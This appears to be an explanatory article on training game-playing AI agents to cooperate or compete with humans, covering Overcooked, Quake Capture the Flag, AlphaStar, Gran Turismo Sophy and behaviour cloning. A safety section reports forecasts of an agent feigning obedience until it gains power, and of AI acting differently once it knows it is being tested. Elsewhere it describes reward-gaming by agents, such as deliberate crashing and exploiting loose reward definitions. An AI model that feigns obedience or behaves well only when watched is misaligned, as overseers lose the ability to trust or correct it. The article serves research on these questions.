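# Training AI agents to share games and virtual worlds with human players

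## What it means for a trained agent to share a game with people

A learned agent is a game character whose behaviour comes from training, unlike older characters, which follow rules that a programmer wrote by hand. Researchers and game studios train such agents to play against people, play on their side, or live alongside them in a virtual world. Most of this work uses reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program improves by trial and error. Sharing a game with people adds a particular difficulty, because a person controls part of what happens and nobody can specify in advance what that person will do.

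A person and an AI agent each control a chef in a kitchen a few squares across. To make onion soup, they have to put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, and carry it away in a dish. The pot holds two onions, and the person arrives with the third. But the agent is standing on the only square from which a chef can reach the pot, holding a dish and waiting for soup that can't start cooking until the third onion goes in. Neither can make progress until the agent steps aside. If the agent does so but returns just as the person moves in, both try to enter the same square, and under the game's rules neither moves.

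The game is a simplified research version of Overcooked. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and Ho, 2019) introduced it as a test of coordination. *On the Utility of External Agent Intention Predictor for Human-AI Coordination* (2024) explains the collision rule, and *BCR-DRL* (2024) identifies Cramped Room as the standard kitchen where avoiding collisions matters most. Two friends playing together would quickly clear a jam, but whether an agent can do so depends largely on whom it trained with.

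### The game as mathematics

In reinforcement learning, an agent observes its situation, acts, and receives a numerical reward. It chooses actions using a policy, usually a neural network, that maps what it observes to a probability for each possible action. Training runs the game many thousands of times and adjusts the network to make actions that led to more reward more likely.

The standard description of a game with several players is a Markov game, which has four parts. The first is a set of states. In the kitchen, a state records where both chefs stand, what each is carrying, how many onions are in the pot and how long it has been cooking. The second is a set of actions for each player, such as moving one square or using the object in front. The third is a transition rule, which gives the probability of each possible next state, given the present state and the actions all the players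 choose at that moment. The collision rule is part of the transition rule, since the result of the person's step depends on the agent's step. The fourth is a reward function for each player. "Markov" means that the present state contains everything from the past that affects what the game does next.

Write π for the agent's policy and ρ for its partner's. The expected return of the pair, counted in the agent's rewards, is

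$$J(\pi,\rho)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^{t}\,r(s_t,a_t,b_t)\right]$$

where the agent draws its action $a_t$ from π, the partner draws $b_t$ from ρ, and the transition rule then produces the next state $s_{t+1}$. In words: let the two play a whole game of T steps, add up the agent's rewards, and average the total over all the ways the game could have gone. The discount γ, a number between 0 and 1, shrinks later rewards if the designer wants early points to count for more. Where players see only part of the state, their policies work from what they have observed.

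Because J depends on the partner's policy ρ, an agent's score is defined only with respect to a particular partner. The policy that maximizes J for a given partner is the best response to that partner. When the partner is human, nobody has the formula for ρ, and it may change. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) tested its Overcooked agents with 25 live players because people behave unpredictably, for example by adapting to their partner.

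The reward functions determine the type of game. In a zero-sum game, one side's gain is exactly the other side's loss. In a common-payoff game, all players receive the same score, as both chefs do when either serves a soup. All other games are mixed-motive games, in which the players' interests partly overlap. For example, two traders may both gain from a deal but disagree about the price.

In a two-player zero-sum game, there is a policy that guarantees the agent a minimum expected result however the opponent plays, so a person who plays strangely cannot push the agent below that minimum. A common-payoff game has no such guarantee. If the person does something the agent never met in training, both can lose points. A developer can therefore hope to build a strong opponent without involving people, but has much less reason to hope for a good teammate that way.

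An agent that shares a person's score exactly can still come into conflict with that person, because the two may believe different things about the situation or about each other. Critch and Krueger (2020) give an example in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, a survey of research that might lower the risk of human extinction from AI. Alice and Bob publish a newsletter together. Alice insists on reading each issue before it goes out, and Bob thinks this is pointless. Both may want the best for the newsletter. Alice may doubt Bob's judgement, or she may trust it and want others to know that she approved the text.

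### Opponent, teammate, assistant, inhabitant

A trained agent playing as an opponent tries to beat the person. A teammate tries to raise a score it shares with the person. An assistant tries to achieve what the person wants, which the game's score may not measure. An inhabitant has its own tasks in the world, such as running a shop or guarding a gate, and people are part of its surroundings.

The difference between a teammate and an assistant becomes clear when the person wants something unusual. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes a player who dislikes onions and picks up only tomatoes in a kitchen stocked with both. The agent had trained with a pool of partners, some skilled and some only partly trained, but all of them had learned from the game's score alone, and the pool was not built to include tastes like this player's. The agent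 ignored the player's tomatoes and kept adding onions, which made mixed soups that matched no order and scored nothing. Its plan was sensible for a teammate, but an assistant would have had to notice the preference from the player's movements and cook tomato soup, even where onion soup scored higher. In the notation above, the assistant's reward function is the person's, and the agent has to infer it during play.

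Coordination researchers study the inhabitant role least, though most characters in commercial games fill it. The inhabitant's games are usually mixed-motive. For example, a shopkeeper should neither give its stock away nor fleece every newcomer. Because there is no single agreed metric to maximize, someone has to decide what counts as good conduct before training can start.

### Where people come in

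People can take part at several stages of the process. The earliest is recording, when people play and the developers log each state and action. Behaviour cloning is supervised training on such a log, in which a network learns to predict what the person did in each recorded situation. The resulting model can then serve as a human proxy, replacing a person as the agent's practice partner or in a later test. People can also play live while the agent is still learning, or watch it and give feedback, for example by picking the better of two games. The developers then test the agent with players who are new to it, and after release they no longer choose who plays.

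Papers on this subject use the word "human" for different kinds of partner. It matters which one a paper means, because a gain with a model cloned from recorded play is weaker evidence than a gain with people at the keyboard. In the Overcooked experiments of *BCR-DRL*, "human" means cloned models of this kind, and in its generalisation study it means a synthetic agent with deliberately random habits. In the user study of *CooT* (2025), it means people at a keyboard, who played a warm-up and then seven games with seven different agents in each of three kitchens.

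In self-play, an agent trains without people, against or alongside copies of itself. In a common-payoff game, this amounts to maximising J(π, π), but the developer cares about J(π, ρ) averaged over the people who will play. The two differ largely because of conventions, which are arbitrary but mutually expected ways of coordinating. Suppose two chefs meet in a corridor and score a point if both keep to their own right or both to their own left. One self-play run settles on right and another on left, and each agent gets a perfect score with its copies. If an agent from the first run is paired with one from the second, a test that researchers call cross-play, they score zero. If seven in ten people keep right, the first agent will average 0.7 with them and the second 0.3, but the developer could not have told from the training records which agent would do better.

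Both agents lack zero-shot coordination, the ability to cooperate well from the first game with a partner they never trained with. Carroll and colleagues found the same weakness in the full cooking game, where self-play agents did very well when paired with themselves and markedly worse when paired with a model of human play.

### Why anyone trains agents for this

One motive is to make better games. *Game Changer* (2024), a podcast episode from the Canadian AI institute Amii, features Andrew Butcher, co-founder of Artificial Agency, which builds technology for game characters that respond to players more naturally. The episode claims that such characters will also make new kinds of game possible, a reasonable hope, though one a founder has for his own product.

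Another motive is scientific. In *Human-Game AI Interaction*, Ashlock, Maghsudi and colleagues report on a June 2022 seminar of just over thirty researchers and developers at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German conference centre for computer science. They argue that virtual worlds are an ideal place to study how people and AI interact. These worlds are often nearly as complex as the real one, but researchers can control them and observe everything in them. Their characters are meant to represent people, and players approach them that way. Players can also do so many different things that it is hard to produce a sensible response.

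The argument about control and observation is the strongest. A researcher can run the same kitchen a thousand times and log every step, which nobody can do with an office. But the log doesn't record the player's reasons, which are often what the researcher wants to know. The claim about complexity fits a large online world much better than Overcooked, where a whole kitchen fits on a small grid. Experiments have to determine whether players really treat a character as a person, and the answer probably varies with the character.

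The remaining motive is safety, where the literature offers more proposals than results. Critch and Krueger list 29 research directions, one of which is a rigorous theory of how several AI systems can pursue a common objective. They worry that this direction might lead to AI systems that are very good at coordinating with each other but leave people out. They suggest that methods for learning to coordinate that can include a human as one of the agents may be considerably safer in the long run than methods that cannot. They add that the methods of 2020 did not seem well suited to including people. The remark takes up two sentences in a long document and no experiment supports it, but the reasoning is easy to follow. If a group of agents can only work together when every member thinks at machine speed and shares a private code, a person cannot join it and will find it hard to supervise.

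In their last direction, on human-compatible equilibria, they extend the idea by asking in which roles there would be little or no incentive to replace a person with a machine, given that the person may be slower, may decide worse, and cannot be inspected as a program's code can. Their informal definition uses a human H, an AI system Q, and a program P that imitates H. The arrangement is human-compatible if neither side would gain by swapping its program for another, and if P playing with Q predicts very well how H plays with Q. P is in effect a human proxy, so the assurance depends on how well P imitates H.

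*Multi-agent safety* (Ngo, 2020) starts from the forecast that general intelligence might emerge from large simulated worlds where many agents compete and cooperate, and each agent's progress sets harder problems for the rest. The skills and motives the agents acquire, such as a drive to amass resources, would matter far more than the official reward, which might be for gathering virtual food. A little further training would probably not remove a motive that years of simulated life had reinforced. An agent put in charge of a company could feign obedience until it had more power.

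Ngo wants people inside the training world from early on. Humans, or avatars representing them, give instructions, and agents receive a large reward for obeying and a large penalty for refusing. The instructions should often conflict with the agents' existing goals, so that only obedience explains the reward. They need not resemble tasks people would want done in reality. He concedes that the approach then depends on whether obedience generalises to real tasks.

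Readers of the post questioned this. One wrote that if agents are told to jump and those that stay off the ground longest are rewarded, they will learn to leap off cliffs. Others pointed out that an agent may obey only because obedience keeps it alive in the simulation, and it would lose that reason outside. Ngo replied that the training would start much earlier than ordinary fine-tuning and could directly discourage competing motives, but he agreed that the concern was real. Nobody in the exchange had run the experiment. Later general-purpose systems mostly learned first from text, which makes the forecast look less likely than it did, but the question of why an agent obeys remains open.

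The most practical of the proposals came from Encultured AI, a start-up that Critch founded with Nick Hay. In August 2022 it announced a platform for safety experiments, beginning with a physics engine for rich interaction between people and artificial agents. The founders wanted to test how AI systems treat soft-bodied creatures, personal boundaries and human cultures. They considered paying people to take part, then decided to offer something people would want anyway. In a second post they compared six kinds of service. They nearly chose healthcare, but privacy law makes health data hard to obtain, so they chose a video game.

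Under Encultured AI's test, an experimental AI that spoiled an online game for everyone, by wrecking things or souring the game's culture, probably should not run unsupervised in the real world either. The company hoped eventually to challenge the leading laboratories to have their systems play in a way that the human players would end up endorsing. One commenter, who saw much about AI but nothing about the game on the company's website, estimated about an 80% chance that the team would give up within a year.

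In *My motivation and theory of change for working in AI healthtech*, Critch (2024) recounts how his work moved from game theory to video game environments with caretaking relationships, and then to healthcare. The game remains a proposal, and his start-up, which now does business as HealthcareAgents, gathers patients' medical records and researches their health questions. He still describes the aim in terms of alignment, since medicine requires an AI to look after people while respecting their autonomy and consent.

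One reader of the announcement objected that once an AI realises it is being tested in a game, its conduct there gives almost no reason to expect the same conduct elsewhere. This objection applies to any safety test inside a game. Thousands of casual players will not keep the test secret, and a few trained experts might, but they would produce too little data. Encultured described bad behaviour in the game as a warning and made no promise about good behaviour, so the objection weakens its wording less than its ambitions. The problem hardly arises for an Overcooked agent, whose policy can only move a chef around a kitchen and has no outside conduct to predict. The method that made such an agent easier to work with might still carry over to other systems. The objection matters more when the system in the game is a general-purpose model that also does other work.

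## Training opponents and mixed teams for competitive games

The guaranteed minimum in two-player zero-sum games, which lets a developer hope to train a strong opponent without involving people, comes from a theorem that John von Neumann proved in 1928. Let J(π, ρ) again be the agent's expected score, with ρ now the opponent's policy. If the game has finitely many strategies and players may randomise among them, there is a number v, the value of the game, such that

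$$\max_{\pi}\min_{\rho}J(\pi,\rho)=\min_{\rho}\max_{\pi}J(\pi,\rho)=v$$

On the left, the agent commits to a policy and the opponent, knowing it, picks the most damaging reply. On the right, the opponent commits first. By the theorem, the order makes no difference, so some policy π\* averages at least v against every possible opponent. When both sides play such policies, they are in equilibrium, meaning that neither gains by changing alone.

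### Rock-paper-scissors

Score a win as 1, a loss as −1 and a draw as 0. Suppose a person plays rock, paper and scissors with probabilities $q_R$, $q_P$ and $q_S$. The agent's expected score from each move is then

$$J(\text{rock})=q_S-q_P,\qquad J(\text{paper})=q_R-q_S,\qquad J(\text{scissors})=q_P-q_R$$

In rock-paper-scissors, if a win scores 1, a loss −1 and a tie 0, the payoffs of the agent's three moves add up to zero whatever the person plays. An agent that plays each move a third of the time therefore averages zero against everyone. A person can exploit any other mixture. If the agent plays rock 40% of the time and the other moves 30% each, a person who always plays paper earns an average of 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.1 a round.

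Self-play can find the safe mixture, but not if an agent trains only against its latest copy. Such an agent learns to play paper to beat rock, then scissors to beat paper, then rock again, and keeps cycling. The standard solution is to train against all its earlier copies. In fictitious play, which George Brown described in 1951, each player repeatedly chooses the best response to the opponent's average play so far, and in two-player zero-sum games those averages approach an equilibrium. Large systems keep old versions of an agent as training opponents for much the same reason. But in a video game with thousands of decisions, nobody can check that a neural network has reached equilibrium, so developers still need testers to look for weaknesses.

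The guarantee is also modest. Against a person who plays rock 60% of the time and the other moves 20% each, the equilibrium agent still averages zero. An agent that always plays paper would average 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4, until the person notices and switches to scissors. To exploit this kind of weakness, the agent has to leave the equilibrium and accept some risk. It does profit from outright blunders without leaving the equilibrium. If the person had a fourth move that lost to everything, the agent would win every time they used it. The theorem also doesn't address whether the agent is fun to play against. People enjoy rock-paper-scissors because they can try to read each other, which they can't do with an opponent that picks its moves at random.

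With three sides, the guarantee disappears. Suppose three players each choose A or B. If one player's choice differs from the other two, that player loses 2 points and the others gain 1 each. If all three agree, nobody gains or loses. All three flipping a coin is an equilibrium, and each player then averages zero. But if two of them always choose A out of habit, the coin-flipper matches them half the time and scores zero, and loses 2 points the other half, for an average of −1. This happens even if the other two never conspired and don't know they share the habit.

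Teammates cause a different difficulty. In a two-against-two game, the theorem still applies if one program controls both members of a team, because the pair then counts as a single player. But the guarantee covers only the pair, so it no longer holds if a person replaces one member. This is why self-play alone so often produces poor teammates for people. Most popular competitive games are team games, so the large projects of 2018 and 2019 ran into this problem.

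### Capture the Flag

DeepMind's project used a modified version of Quake III Arena, a first-person shooter from 1999. Two teams try to carry each other's flag back to their own base, and tagging an opponent sends them back to theirs. The team with more captures after five minutes wins. In *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning*, Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2018) describe agents that saw only the points they had scored and a coarse image of 84 by 84 pixels from their own viewpoint. The agents had no communication channel, and the map changed from game to game.

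The researchers trained 30 agents at once. For each game, the system picked one agent at random and drew three others from the population, favouring those of similar skill so that the result would be uncertain. It then split the four into teams at random, so no agent could rely on a particular partner. Each agent played about 450,000 games.

A win or loss is a thin signal for a game in which each player makes 4,500 decisions, and agents that received nothing else learned nothing. The researchers therefore let each agent have its own reward for 13 events, such as picking up the flag, seeing a teammate capture it, or getting tagged. If $e_t$ is the event at step t, agent p's reward is $w_p(e_t)$, where the weights $w_p$ are themselves subject to selection. Training then runs on two levels:

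$$\text{inner: maximise }\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\, w_p(e_t)\Big]\qquad\qquad \text{outer: maximise }\Pr(p\text{'s team wins})$$

Reinforcement learning handles the inner level. The outer level works like evolution, in which a clearly weaker agent copies the network, reward weights and learning settings of a stronger one, with occasional random changes of 20% up or down. Early in training, the agents' reward weights gave a large reward for picking up the enemy flag. Later that reward shrank, while the reward for tagging and the penalty for conceding a capture doubled. Agents trained by self-play on the game's ordinary points levelled off below strong human players.

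Forty people with experience of such games then played in tournaments, seven games each, in randomly mixed teams. They could not talk to each other, and the organisers did not tell them which players were agents. On average, a pair of people captured 16 fewer flags per game than a pair of agents. People beat two agents only when they had an agent as a teammate, and these mixed teams had a 5% chance of winning.

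The 5% is weaker evidence than Jaderberg and colleagues suggest that the agents can cooperate with teammates they have never met. It compares a team of one person and one agent with a team of two agents, so it mostly measures how much a team loses when a person replaces an agent. A very strong player can also win with a weak partner while ignoring them. A follow-up article, Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2019), reports better evidence from a survey in which *Capture the Flag* participants rated the agents as more collaborative than the human players, although those human players were strangers who had no way to talk to each other.

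DeepMind also asked two professional games testers to look for weaknesses in the agents, and press accounts differ because they cite different tests. According to the supplement to the 2018 paper, the testers first played on a single complex map and were winning consistently after six hours. They had studied the routes the agents preferred, drawn maps, and talked each other round those routes. When the maps then changed every game, the testers found no reliable strategy, winning 25% of games and drawing 6.3%. The paper gives their practice time for this second result as 12 hours, but doesn't make clear whether that includes the first six. PBS's *DeepMind AI agents team up to trounce humans at video games* reports the six-hour result, while PC Gamer's *The AI that kicked ass at Quake 3 CTF is learning how* quotes the paper's sentence on the 12-hour one. IEEE Spectrum's *deep mind gets software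 agents to work together to beat a multiplayer* notes that the 2019 *Science* article gave the 12-hour result and left the six-hour one to a supplementary document.

The defeat on the fixed map is a more useful finding for a game studio, because most commercial games ship with a fixed set of maps and their players have far more than six hours to learn them.

### OpenAI Five and AlphaStar

OpenAI Five played Dota 2, in which two teams of five heroes fight for control of a map. It learned by self-play, mostly against its current version and partly against older ones. On 13 April 2019 it beat OG, the reigning world champions, by two games to none. *A Comprehensive Review of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Video Games* (Li, Ji et al., 2025) mistakenly places this match at The International 2018, the tournament where OG won its title. The teams could choose from only 17 of the game's more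 than 100 heroes. OpenAI then opened the system to the public for a few days and reported that it won 99.4% of more than 7,000 competitive games.

At the same event, OpenAI showed a cooperative mode in which people and agents played on the same side. The public could also try it. The agents had not practised with people. One professional who took part said afterwards that her AI teammate had sacrificed itself to save her. Her comment about an exhibition game does not show whether having a person on a team made it play better or worse, or what happened when the person wanted to follow a different plan.

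AlphaStar, DeepMind's agent for the strategy game StarCraft II, departed further from pure self-play. StarCraft players build an economy and an army at the same time, and an agent that begins with random actions will almost never find a workable plan. DeepMind therefore began with supervised learning on about 971,000 recorded games by good human players. The theory of zero-sum games does not require human data, but the recordings gave the agent a starting point that trial and error would have taken very long to reach. They also kept the agent exposed to strategies that people use.

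The agents then trained by reinforcement learning in what DeepMind called a league. The main agents practised against the whole league, including frozen copies of past players. The league also included "exploiters", which were trained to find weaknesses rather than to become good all-round players. Some exploiters targeted the current main agents, and others targeted the league as a whole. This design addresses the problem of agents cycling between strategies, as in rock-paper-scissors. When an exploiter finds a strategy that beats a main agent, the main agent must learn to counter it without forgetting how to beat other strategies.

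DeepMind then entered AlphaStar anonymously on the game's European ladder, where ordinary players compete for rank, against people who had agreed that they might face it. It reached Grandmaster, the highest league, with all three of the game's races, and rated above 99.8% of ranked players. A ladder is a broader test than a show match because the opponents vary and are not chosen in advance. But players have little chance to study an anonymous opponent, so the ladder measures how well an agent does against people who have not prepared for it.

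### Making the contest fair

A program can win a shooting game through better tactics or by reacting faster and aiming more accurately. Jaderberg and colleagues measured both people and agents in Capture the Flag to see how much of the agents' advantage came from faster reactions and better aim.

| Measure in Capture the Flag | People | Agents |
|---|---|---|
| Time from an opponent's first appearance to an attempted tag | 559 ms | 258 ms |
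| Time from first appearance to a successful tag | 627 ms | 233 ms |
| Share of tag attempts that hit | 48% | 80% |
| Share of tags made at long range | 17% | 0.5% |

People had a sharper picture and finer control, which probably explains the last row. At close range, the agents were far quicker and more accurate. To find out how much this mattered, the researchers handicapped the agents in games against the scripted characters that come with Quake. Discarding some of the agents' shots at random cut their accuracy to about 40%, below the human level, and their win rate fell from 100% to 90%. Slowing their successful tags to an average of 375 ms made no difference, and at 448 ms they still won 85% of games. The agents did not retrain under these handicaps, so they might have done better with practice. But a scripted opponent may punish slowness less than a good human player would.

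The 2019 follow-up addressed this by training the agents with the handicap, delaying everything they saw by 267 ms, a lag comparable to the reaction times reported for people who play video games. Strong players won 21% of their games against these agents, intermediate players 12%, and the testers looking for exploits 30%. The delayed agents made about as many tags as people did, but captured and recovered more flags. This is good evidence that the agents' advantage didn't come only from faster reflexes. The two sides still weren't equal, because a constant delay is easier to plan around than the lapses in human attention.

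AlphaStar's first public matches, in January 2019, started a dispute over action rates. The agent had beaten two professionals 5–0 each, and DeepMind pointed out that it averaged about 280 actions a minute, fewer than its opponents. Critics replied that the average was the wrong measure because professionals pad their totals with redundant clicks, whereas almost all of the agent's actions had an effect. In the decisive battles, it also exceeded 1,000 precise actions a minute, which no human can match. This early version could also see the whole visible map at once, without moving a camera.

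The critics were right about the measure, and DeepMind changed the rules for the ladder. The later agent had to move a camera much as a person does, and could make at most 22 distinct actions in any five seconds. An agent limited only to 280 actions a minute could make most of them in a burst no human could match, which the five-second limit largely prevents.

Restricting what an agent sees has less predictable effects. Gran Turismo Sophy, Sony's racing agent, originally received the exact positions, speeds and accelerations of the other cars from the game. A 2025 version drives from camera views and onboard motion readings, although during training a second network that scores its choices still receives the full information. Sony AI's *Gran Turismo Sophy™, Five Years On* (2026) reports that this version came first against 19 opponents even when it started at the back of the grid. It beat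 the original agent on the Tokyo track because the images showed which way the other cars were facing, while the original agent's data represented each car as a single point.

Some developers don't think this kind of fairness matters. In *On Multi-Agent Learning in Team Sports Games* (2019), Zhao, Borovikov and colleagues at the game publisher Electronic Arts wanted agents that were enjoyable to play with. They were willing to give an agent information that no player has, as long as its behaviour looked human. That seems reasonable for a shopkeeper or a midfielder, but an opponent that always knows where the player is hiding will feel unfair, however human its movements look.

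### Writing conduct into the reward

Zhao and colleagues at Electronic Arts argue that "winning isn't everything", and their small experiments illustrate how closely an agent's treatment of its teammates depends on its reward. In a simplified two-against-two ball game, they trained one agent alongside a scripted teammate. When the agent gained 0.8 points each time anyone on its team won the ball and lost 0.8 each time the team lost it, it learned nothing useful. When the same reward depended on the agent's own possession, it hogged the ball. Its team was winning, but the agent scored 54% of all the goals in the match and its teammate scored 20%. The teammate also had the ball less than either opponent, a role few people would want.

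In Dota 2, OpenAI used a parameter called team spirit to balance individual and team rewards. Each hero's reward was a weighted average of its own reward and its team's mean reward. The weight on the team rose during training, so heroes could learn the basics from their own successes before learning to make sacrifices. Such a parameter sets how much the team's reward counts for an agent, but it doesn't limit what the agent may do to an opponent.

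In racing, a driver who rams a rival into a gravel trap may gain a place. The rules forbid this, but they are much vaguer than the rules of chess, and human stewards watch the replay to decide who was to blame. When Sony AI began work on its racing agent Sophy in 2020, it had neither a precise statement of racing etiquette nor a set of judged incidents from which the agent could learn it. The reward had to substitute for both. It combined eight components, which covered progress round the track, smooth steering, collisions and etiquette.

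A little arithmetic shows why the weights were hard to set. Say that a clean pass is worth b points, a collision costs c, and an attempted pass ends in a collision with probability p. Trying to pass pays off when

$$(1-p)\,b>p\,c,\qquad\text{that is, when}\qquad p<\frac{b}{b+c}$$

If the penalty for a collision equals the reward for a pass, the agent will attempt passes with almost a 50% chance of a crash. If the penalty is nine times the reward, it will accept a crash risk of up to 10%. At 99 times, the limit is 1%, and since few gaps in traffic are that safe, the agent will usually stay behind a slower car. The real reward has more terms but involves the same trade-off.

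Assigning blame for collisions is a further difficulty. If the agent is penalized for every contact, including contact that others cause, it learns to give way to anyone aggressive, and human players soon notice. Penalizing it only for contact it causes requires a formula for fault. The 2022 *Nature* paper on Sophy combined several collision penalties, including one for any contact and another for hitting a car from behind. Peter Wurman of Sony AI has said it was difficult to find a setting in which the agent held its line confidently and still respected its opponents.

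A week before Sophy's first public races in July 2021, it was crashing into opponents on purpose and blocking them aggressively in internal tests. Testers at Polyphony Digital, the studio that makes Gran Turismo, warned that stewards would disqualify it. The researchers changed the reward and trained new agents within the week. Sophy then won two of the three races, but four of the world's best players won the team contest 86 points to 70. In the October rematch, copies of an improved version finished first and second in every race and won 104 to 52.

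The *Nature* paper appeared in February 2022. A year later, Sophy entered Gran Turismo 7 as a limited-time event on four circuits. It became a permanent feature in November 2023, with more than 340 cars on nine tracks, and from March 2025 players could choose its car, tuning, and rates of tyre and fuel use. Version 3.0 came in December 2025 with a paid expansion. Over these releases, the aim changed from beating champions to giving players of every level a race they could enjoy and might win. Sony AI's history describes this change in detail, with release dates and car counts, but includes no measurements of whether ordinary players find Sophy fair or fun, which matters most for a commercial opponent.

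### Agents that take coaching

A studio that settles on one set of reward weights settles on it for every player. In July 2026, a large team at Sony published a way to postpone the choice until the game is running. Capobianco, van Seijen and colleagues (2026), in *Coachable Agents for Interactive Gameplay*, train a single policy that can do the same task in many styles, such as driving gently on the tyres or fighting only with a spear. The reward has a fixed part for the task and an adjustable part for style:

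$$r(s,a;\theta)=r_{\text{task}}(s,a)+\sum_{i=1}^{N}\theta_i\,r_{\text{style }i}(s,a)$$

Each $\theta_i$ sets how strongly the agent should follow style i. The network receives θ as input along with its observations of the game. The best action in a given situation depends on θ, so the network has to learn a whole family of behaviours. After training, a player or designer can change how the agent behaves by changing these numbers, without further training. A negative value discourages a style. In Gran Turismo, reversing the penalty for tyre wear produced a car that drifts through corners.

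During training, many copies of the game run in parallel. Each uses a single value of θ for a whole episode and sends its experience to a shared store. The reward for a stored action depends on the requested style. Striking a machine with a spear, for example, earns a style reward if the request is for close combat but none if it is for traps. The learner can therefore compute what each action would have earned under four other randomly drawn requests, and train on all five versions. In tests without this relabelling, both the win rate and adherence to the requested style fell sharply.

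The choice of practice requests also mattered. The most ambitious test was in Horizon Forbidden West, an adventure game whose heroine fights animal-like robots. Many of the 18 styles trained for it conflict. Activating them all at random strengths gave a muddled signal and poor results, so Capobianco and colleagues mostly activated one style at a time and varied its strength.

They then ran 57,000 battles, ten for each combination of five separately trained policies, 20 requests (the 18 styles, no style, and avoiding one favourite weapon), 19 kinds of enemy and three locations. In general, the agent did most of its damage by the requested means. Following a request more closely lowered the win rate, and the user could set this trade-off. As the weight on close combat rose, the win rate fell from nearly 100% to about 40%. When a script changed the requested weapon mid-fight, the agent switched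 in an average of 3.5 steps, or 0.7 seconds. In Gran Turismo, saving tyres or fuel could postpone a pit stop by as much as 60%, but the agent lost two or three seconds a lap when it saved as much as it could.

The coachable agent, which learned many styles, sometimes won more often than agents that learned only one. Agents trained only to damage machines in a state of electric shock did 56% of their damage that way and won 71% of their battles. The coachable agent did only 41% of its damage that way but won 99% of its battles. The researchers suggest that practising other styles helped it explore and understand the game. It also coped with some situations outside its training, winning 95% of its fights against a flying machine though it had never practised against anything that flies. But against two Thunderjaws, among its toughest enemies, it won 23%, compared with 75% against one.

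In these battles, the agent fought only the game's own scripted machines, and a program issued the mid-fight requests. The results show that the agent follows instructions quickly and reliably, but it hasn't been tested with a person giving the instructions or fighting next to it. The Gran Turismo agent has an aggressiveness setting that is relevant to Sophy's old problem. Two of the agent's style numbers change the size of a penalty zone around other cars, so a studio could offer beginners a cautious rival and experts a more aggressive one.

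Somebody still has to write the reward for each style, and the agent will optimize exactly what is written. In one Horizon style, Aloy has to remove components from the machines, which skilled players do with careful shots. The reward counted a component as removed whether it came off whole or in pieces, so the agent learned to fire explosives, which often took off several components at once.

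## Training a teammate against a model of human play

Take the corridor game again, where a self-play pair always scores 1. Suppose that half of all training runs settle on left and half on right, while people keep left 80% of the time. An agent that keeps left averages 0.8 with people, and one that keeps right averages 0.2. The average over training runs is

$$\tfrac12(0.8)+\tfrac12(0.2)=0.5$$

An agent trained by self-play scores 0.5 on average, the same as one that tosses a coin. The average would still be 0.5 if 99% of people kept left, because self-play doesn't connect the agent's choice with theirs. If the developer had watched people in corridors first, the agent would keep left and score 0.8.

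Carroll and colleagues use two tiny games to show why this problem doesn't affect an agent playing as an opponent. In the competitive game, the agent plans for the worst case and expects 3 points, but gets 7 if the human makes a mistake. In the cooperative game, the agent aims for a result worth 8, which it can reach only if the human aims for it too. If the human chooses the other option, both get 1, the lowest possible score.

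### Record, clone, respond

The standard remedy starts with recordings of people playing together. Behaviour cloning then fits a model $\hat\rho$ to the recordings D, which consist of situations s and the actions b that people took in them:

$$\hat\rho=\arg\max_{\rho}\sum_{(s,b)\in D}\log\rho(b\mid s)$$

The formula selects the model that gives the highest probability to what people actually did. If 80 of 100 recorded people kept left, the model keeps left with probability 0.8. The developer then freezes this human proxy, puts it in the partner's seat, and uses reinforcement learning to find the best response to it:

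$$\pi^{*}=\arg\max_{\pi}J(\pi,\hat\rho)$$

Because the proxy no longer changes, the learner can treat it as part of the game's rules, like the time a soup takes to cook.

The developer would get a lower score by skipping the last step and releasing the clone itself. If people keep left 80% of the time, a clone that does the same scores 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68 with them, while the best response always keeps left and scores 0.8.

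### The 2019 Overcooked study

Carroll and colleagues tested this method in five kitchens. Cramped Room is so small that the chefs collide. Asymmetric Advantages puts one chef nearer the onions and the other nearer the serving counter, so each should specialise. In Coordination Ring, the chefs share a narrow loop and need to move round it in compatible directions. In Forced Coordination, neither chef can make a soup alone. In Counter Circuit, the best plan is to pass onions across a counter instead of carrying them round it.

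The researchers recruited pairs of players through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. They discarded pairs that scored below roughly what one person could manage alone, which left 12 to 17 recordings per kitchen, each about 1,200 steps long. They split each kitchen's recordings into two groups and trained a model to imitate the players in each. The agent practised with one model, and the other served as the human proxy in the tests.

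The best response was hard to train from scratch because agents paired with a competent clone from the beginning often learned to let the clone do all the cooking. The researchers therefore began with self-play and gradually replaced the agent's copy of itself with the clone, except in Forced Coordination, where an idle agent earns nothing. They compared the resulting agent with a self-play agent, an agent from a population of three that had trained together, and the clone itself.

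Each soup earned 20 points, and a game lasted 400 steps. When paired with the proxy, the self-play and population agents struggled to match the clone, which had never been trained for reward. The best response did better than both but fell short of an agent trained directly with the test proxy. That gap shows how much the best response lost by training with an inaccurate model.

The researchers also tried planning in the two kitchens where the computation was feasible. A planner designed for a partner that followed the ideal joint plan did badly with the proxy, partly because the proxy moved much more slowly than the plan required. A planner given an exact model of the proxy did well. But a planner that used the practice clone as its model could do worse than either when paired with the proxy, because the two chefs often got stuck in a loop for the rest of the game.

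Sixty people then each played all five kitchens with one type of agent. The best-response agent beat both other agents in three kitchens and roughly matched the better of them in the other two. Its advantage across all kitchens was statistically significant against the self-play agent (p = 0.01) and the population agent (p < 0.01). In some kitchens, a person playing with this agent outscored two people playing together.

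Those figures leave out 41 games, some because the recordings were broken and many because the participants, who knew their partner was an AI, mostly watched it or got in its way. With the uncooperative games included, the advantage over self-play falls just short of statistical significance (p = 0.06). Excluding these games makes sense if the aim is to measure coordination between willing partners, but players of a released game will test an agent's limits in the same way.

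The method did least well in Forced Coordination and Counter Circuit, where the cloned models played poorly, so the agent learned to expect the wrong things. In one starting position of Asymmetric Advantages, the agent left most of the hard work to its partner.

The differences between agents were smaller with people than with the proxy, probably because people adapt. In Cramped Room, the self-play agent kept trying to take the same route to the serving counter even when someone stood in the way. People learned to move, but the proxy could not. In Coordination Ring, the self-play agent kept walking into people until they gave way, while the best-response agent, when carrying onions, usually adapted to the direction people chose.

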